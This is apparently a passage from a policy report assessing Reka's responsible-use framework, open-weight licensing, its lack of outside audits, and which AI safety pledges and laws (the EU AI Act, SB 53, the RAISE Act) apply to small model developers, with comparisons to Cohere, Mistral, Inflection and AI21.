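Reka's *Where multimodal reasoning is built*, in a version from after July 2026, still advertises Edge for surveillance and for detecting objects from drones. The framework permits both, provided that the surveillance has lawful authority, a defined purpose and proportionate limits. The advertisement doesn't mention these conditions.

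### Weights that Reka can't recall

Reka can withdraw support from a customer with a contract, but it has no such relationship with people who downloaded its older models. The Apache 2.0 licence that Reka chose for Flash 3 and Flash 3.1 doesn't restrict what the models are used for, and its copyright grant is irrevocable. Reka therefore can't impose the framework's July 2026 bans on copies downloaded in 2025, though the law still applies to the people using them.

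Withdrawing the files would not help much. At one point, Flash 3's page on Hugging Face listed 29 quantized versions and two with further training. Most would presumably stay online if Reka deleted the original.

Reka has kept more control over the current Edge. It advertises the model as open source, but the licence is the Business Source License 1.1, which is more restrictive. Anyone may use the model for research and development. Organizations with less than $1 million in annual revenue may also use it commercially for free, while larger ones have to ask Reka for a commercial licence. Reka can then question them about their plans and write its bans into the contract, but a surveillance firm below the revenue limit doesn't have to contact Reka. In its standard form, the licence is also replaced by an open-source one after four years at most.

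### Rho-1 and the missing evidence

In its framework, Reka promises to assess every new capability "for both benefit and misuse before release". The first obvious test of this promise was Rho-1, which came out about eleven weeks later and can generate video and control robots. Reka introduced it with a demonstration and an account of its architecture, neither of which mentions a misuse assessment. Reka may still have done one, since the framework doesn't require it to publish the result.

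The immediate danger is limited because Rho-1 has no public weights, according to gen-ai.news' *Reka Releases Rho-1* (2026). A distilled version can make a 5.3-second clip in about one second, fast enough for someone with wide access to produce fake footage in bulk. The assessment will therefore matter more if Reka opens up the model.

The framework also does not suit Rho-1 well. Reka wrote it mainly for models that interpret video. It includes a detailed standard for security cameras but none for robots, and covers labelling generated content only briefly. In the merger announcement, Malinowski argued that robots able to simulate the consequences of an action before taking it would make AI "much safer". That is plausible if the simulations are accurate, but even the leading models did badly on Reka's own physics test.

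Reka's document is a responsible-use policy. Unlike a frontier safety policy, it does not specify dangerous capabilities that would trigger safeguards or a halt in development. This omission is defensible for a vision model with 7 billion parameters, because much larger models with more dangerous knowledge are free to download. It would be a serious gap if Reka went back to building large general models.

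The lack of outside checks is harder to excuse. Every high-risk deployment should have a file of fourteen items, from a data-flow map to the signed approval. Reka promises to support reasonable audit requests from customers, but it doesn't commit to an independent audit or to publishing any of the file. It mentions two standards for managing AI risk, from the American agency NIST and the international body ISO, but claims no certification. Passengers filmed by the camera have the least access, since Reka expects them to complain to the transit company.

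None of these documents contains an independent safety test of a Reka model or a report of an incident involving one, though that doesn't prove there have been none. Reka could publish some evidence itself without exposing any customer's video, such as a yearly count of the high-risk uses it had approved and refused. Compiling the count would take a company of fifty people very little time, and it would show whether Reka had ever refused a request.

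## Which safety commitments and laws reach developers of this size?

Very few safety rules apply to Reka as a developer of AI models. It isn't on any of the main public lists of companies that have signed safety pledges, and its models are far too small for the American laws on frontier AI. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, whose basic duties for general-purpose models probably apply to Reka, though the strictest ones don't.

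### Who signed what

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including Inflection, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Cohere and Nvidia joined in a second group that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists their promises to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems can and can't do.

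Signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promised to publish a safety framework that includes the circumstances in which they might not deploy a model. The UK government announced 16 signatories, among them Cohere, Inflection and Mistral.

| Scheme | Known participants among the six | Reka | Could Reka have joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Inflection, Cohere | Not on the list as of 12 September 2023 | Probably only by invitation |
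| Seoul commitments (2024) | Cohere, Inflection, Mistral | Not on the list as of December 2025 | Probably; four companies joined late |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Cohere, Mistral | Not on the list as of 9 September 2026 | Yes, at any time |
| OECD reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process (2025) | AI21 | No filing known | Yes; reporting is voluntary |
| White House accord (2026) | None | Not on the list as of 29 September 2026 | Probably only by invitation |

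Small developers could join the Seoul commitments. MLex (2025) reported that Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, signed up after the summit, along with Nvidia and two Chinese companies. The EU code is even easier to join, since any provider of a general-purpose model can sign by sending in a form, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Pleias, a small French developer. Reka may just not have got round to signing, since nothing it has published suggests that it objects to the code.

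The 2026 accord is narrower. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. Reka's own framework does not firmly commit to either of these two checks.

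### What the other developers wrote

Inflection was the first of the six to publish a detailed policy. *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) came out in October, when the company's main product was the assistant Pi. A model that failed internal tests could not launch. The safety team did not report to the product or technical teams, and it could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Mental health professionals helped test sensitive conversations, and Inflection was investigating whether its models posed a biosecurity risk. It also monitored its chatbot around the clock for suspicious use, which a company cannot do when its models run on customers' machines.

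Despite its title, the policy doesn't specify how dangerous a model would have to be before Inflection stopped developing it. Some of its measures were still only planned, including opening the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, to the wider public by the end of 2023, and publishing a technical paper on safety.

Less than five months later, Inflection's leaders and most of its staff left for Microsoft. The remaining company still signed the Seoul commitments that May, promising to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It had not published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether Inflection formally withdrew its 2023 policy. A licence-and-hire deal can leave a policy in place with almost nobody left to carry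 it out. Small developers face a greater risk of this because they are the usual targets of such deals.

Cohere met the Paris deadline on the summit's last day. Its framework (Cohere, 2025) deliberately sets no thresholds for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Cohere argues that research on these risks is immature, and that studies of biological risk don't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. The company concentrates on harms it can observe in business settings, and rates discrimination in summaries of job applicants' résumés as likely and severe. It considers malware unlikely because companies control what employees do with their tools.

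Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from its earlier models. This clear rule would catch a model that had become worse at refusing harmful requests, but it is much weaker against new dangers. If a model gained the ability to break into computer systems, Cohere would have no earlier score to compare it with unless it already tested for that. Small declines could also add up over several releases. Cohere's reliance on corporate controls makes little sense for the Command models whose weights it has published, since a criminal can download one and run it outside those controls.

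When it introduced the framework in February 2025, Cohere said that it was "not focused on speculative risks". At least one of those risks is no longer speculative, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Cohere's models are well behind Mythos, but the company is raising billions to catch up.

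Publishing a framework is a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve that existed in late 2025, including Cohere's. It found that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%.

By June 2026, two years after signing the Seoul commitments, Mistral had published no safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave it an F (0.33 on a scale where an A is 4) and ranked it last of nine companies. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI and grades companies partly on their plans for handling them, so Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks, was bound to score badly. But Mistral also failed the section on current harms, where it did poorly on standard safety benchmarks. The institute also found that Mistral seeks military work while disclaiming responsibility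 for how customers deploy its systems.

Mistral does some safety work. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight Mistral model that checks text and images. A developer writes a rule as an ordinary question, and Shieldstral answers yes or no with a safety score. Mistral has also signed the EU code, so if it trains a model in the EU's most advanced class, it has to give regulators a safety framework, though it may not have to publish all of it.

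AI21 gave the most detail about testing. In its OECD report, AI21 (2025) describes 60 rules of behaviour, or "tenets". For each one, testers write thousands of "attack prompts" meant to make the model break it. AI21 also hires outside firms to test its models and often runs the same tests itself to compare results. Reka had published nothing this specific at the time. But the report contains no test results, and AI21 used nearly the same passage about tenets and attack prompts to answer questions about biased data, risks to the environment and benefits to society. A year later, AI21 stopped developing the Jamba models it had been testing.

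Adept signed none of the pledges. It lost most of its staff to Amazon the month after the Seoul summit.

### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, the model itself and its use. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven, including AI21, wrote reports on their main models, and the team compiled reports for six others, including Mistral. It then sent each company its scores and considered the replies before finalizing the scores.

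AI21 scored 66 out of 100, behind only IBM and Writer, while Mistral scored 18. The average was about 41. The method favours companies that take part, because they can disclose new information in their reports. But taking part can't fully explain AI21's score, since Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta also did so and none scored above 41. AI21 was far smaller than those four, so a lack of staff is a weak reason for disclosing little.

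The older scores are 34 for Cohere and 21 for Inflection, both from the first edition in October 2023, and 33 for Adept, from May 2024. The indicators have changed since then, so these scores aren't comparable with the new ones. None of the three editions covers Reka. A high score would only show that a company is open about its model, and the model could still be unsafe.

### How much compute Reka has used

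A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to calculate the prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

| Model | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (2024) | 6 × 7 billion × 4.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2% |
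| Flash (2024) | 6 × 21 billion × 5 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 6% |
| Rho-1 (2026) | 320 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of peak speed | About 10^24 | 10% |

The 40% figure for Rho-1 is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even at full speed those chips would have performed only about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

Reka never disclosed the size of Core, its largest model, so the formula can't be applied to it, but the number of chips gives a rough ceiling on its training compute. At its height, Reka had 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would have taken about three months to reach 10^25 FLOP, even if none were used for Flash, Edge or trial runs. Core was therefore probably below 10^25 FLOP, though perhaps not far below. Reaching 10^26 would have taken more than two years.

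### Which laws apply

The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Flash, Rho-1 and the 2024 Edge all exceed this. The current Edge has the same number of parameters as the 2024 version, so it would pass the threshold with about 2.4 trillion training tokens, a modest number for a recent model.

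The second threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). Developers of such models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Reka's recent models are far below this threshold.

A company that offers an ordinary general-purpose model in the EU has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Models on the market by then, including Reka's Flash 3 and Flash 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The current Edge came out later and has no grace period, and neither does Rho-1 if Reka offers it to European customers.

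Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes clear that the exemption doesn't extend to copyright. It doesn't cover the summary of training data either. Flash 3.1 should qualify for the exemption because of its Apache licence. Edge probably doesn't, because its licence restricts commercial use by larger companies, and the Commission doesn't accept such licences as open source. Reka would then have to provide full documentation for Edge.

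Because Reka hasn't signed the EU code, it has to show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. The European Commission expects companies that haven't signed to report their measures and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also send them more requests for information. Signing would probably be less work for a company of fifty people. Reka would need to follow only the chapters on transparency and copyright, because the long chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

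The American laws have much higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Only those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must meet its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. Rho-1 was trained with about a hundredth of that compute. Cohere and Mistral may soon have enough revenue, but they would also have to pass the compute threshold to be covered.

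### Should smaller developers have lighter duties?

Governments have mostly assumed that smaller developers should face lighter duties. British government guidance on frontier AI safety in 2023 was meant for only a few leading companies. The reasoning is that the worst capabilities, such as serious help with a biological weapon, will appear first in the most capable models. A weaker model adds little danger when anyone can download a stronger one for free. Compliance also has fixed costs. A team of five would be a tenth of Reka's staff but a negligible share of Google's, so heavy duties for all developers could leave the field to the largest companies.

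This is a good argument for exempting Reka from the rules on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring surveillance and defence, where harm depends much less on general ability. A model that analyses camera footage only has to be good enough to follow a person through a crowd. Small size can make the problem worse, because small models are easier to run offline, where the developer can't monitor them, and open weights can't be withdrawn once released.

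Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the law should deal with such uses directly, whoever trained the model. The AI Act partly does this by banning social scoring and restricting live face recognition by police in public places, however small the model. Regulating uses is a better principle than lowering the thresholds until they catch a company like Reka, but the Act leaves a large gap in one of Reka's markets because it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

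Rules on use also put much of the burden on the customer. A transit company can't judge whether a camera system is accurate enough for its stations unless the developer has tested the model and shares the results. It would be reasonable to expect small developers to do both for every sensitive use they advertise. A company could limit the cost by advertising fewer such uses.

A company in Reka's position needs to make only a modest commitment on catastrophic risk. METR has drafted an example safety framework for "pre-frontier" AI. Reka could commit to writing a full frontier safety policy before starting any training run above 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is about ten times the compute of Rho-1, so the commitment would require almost nothing of Reka at its present scale.
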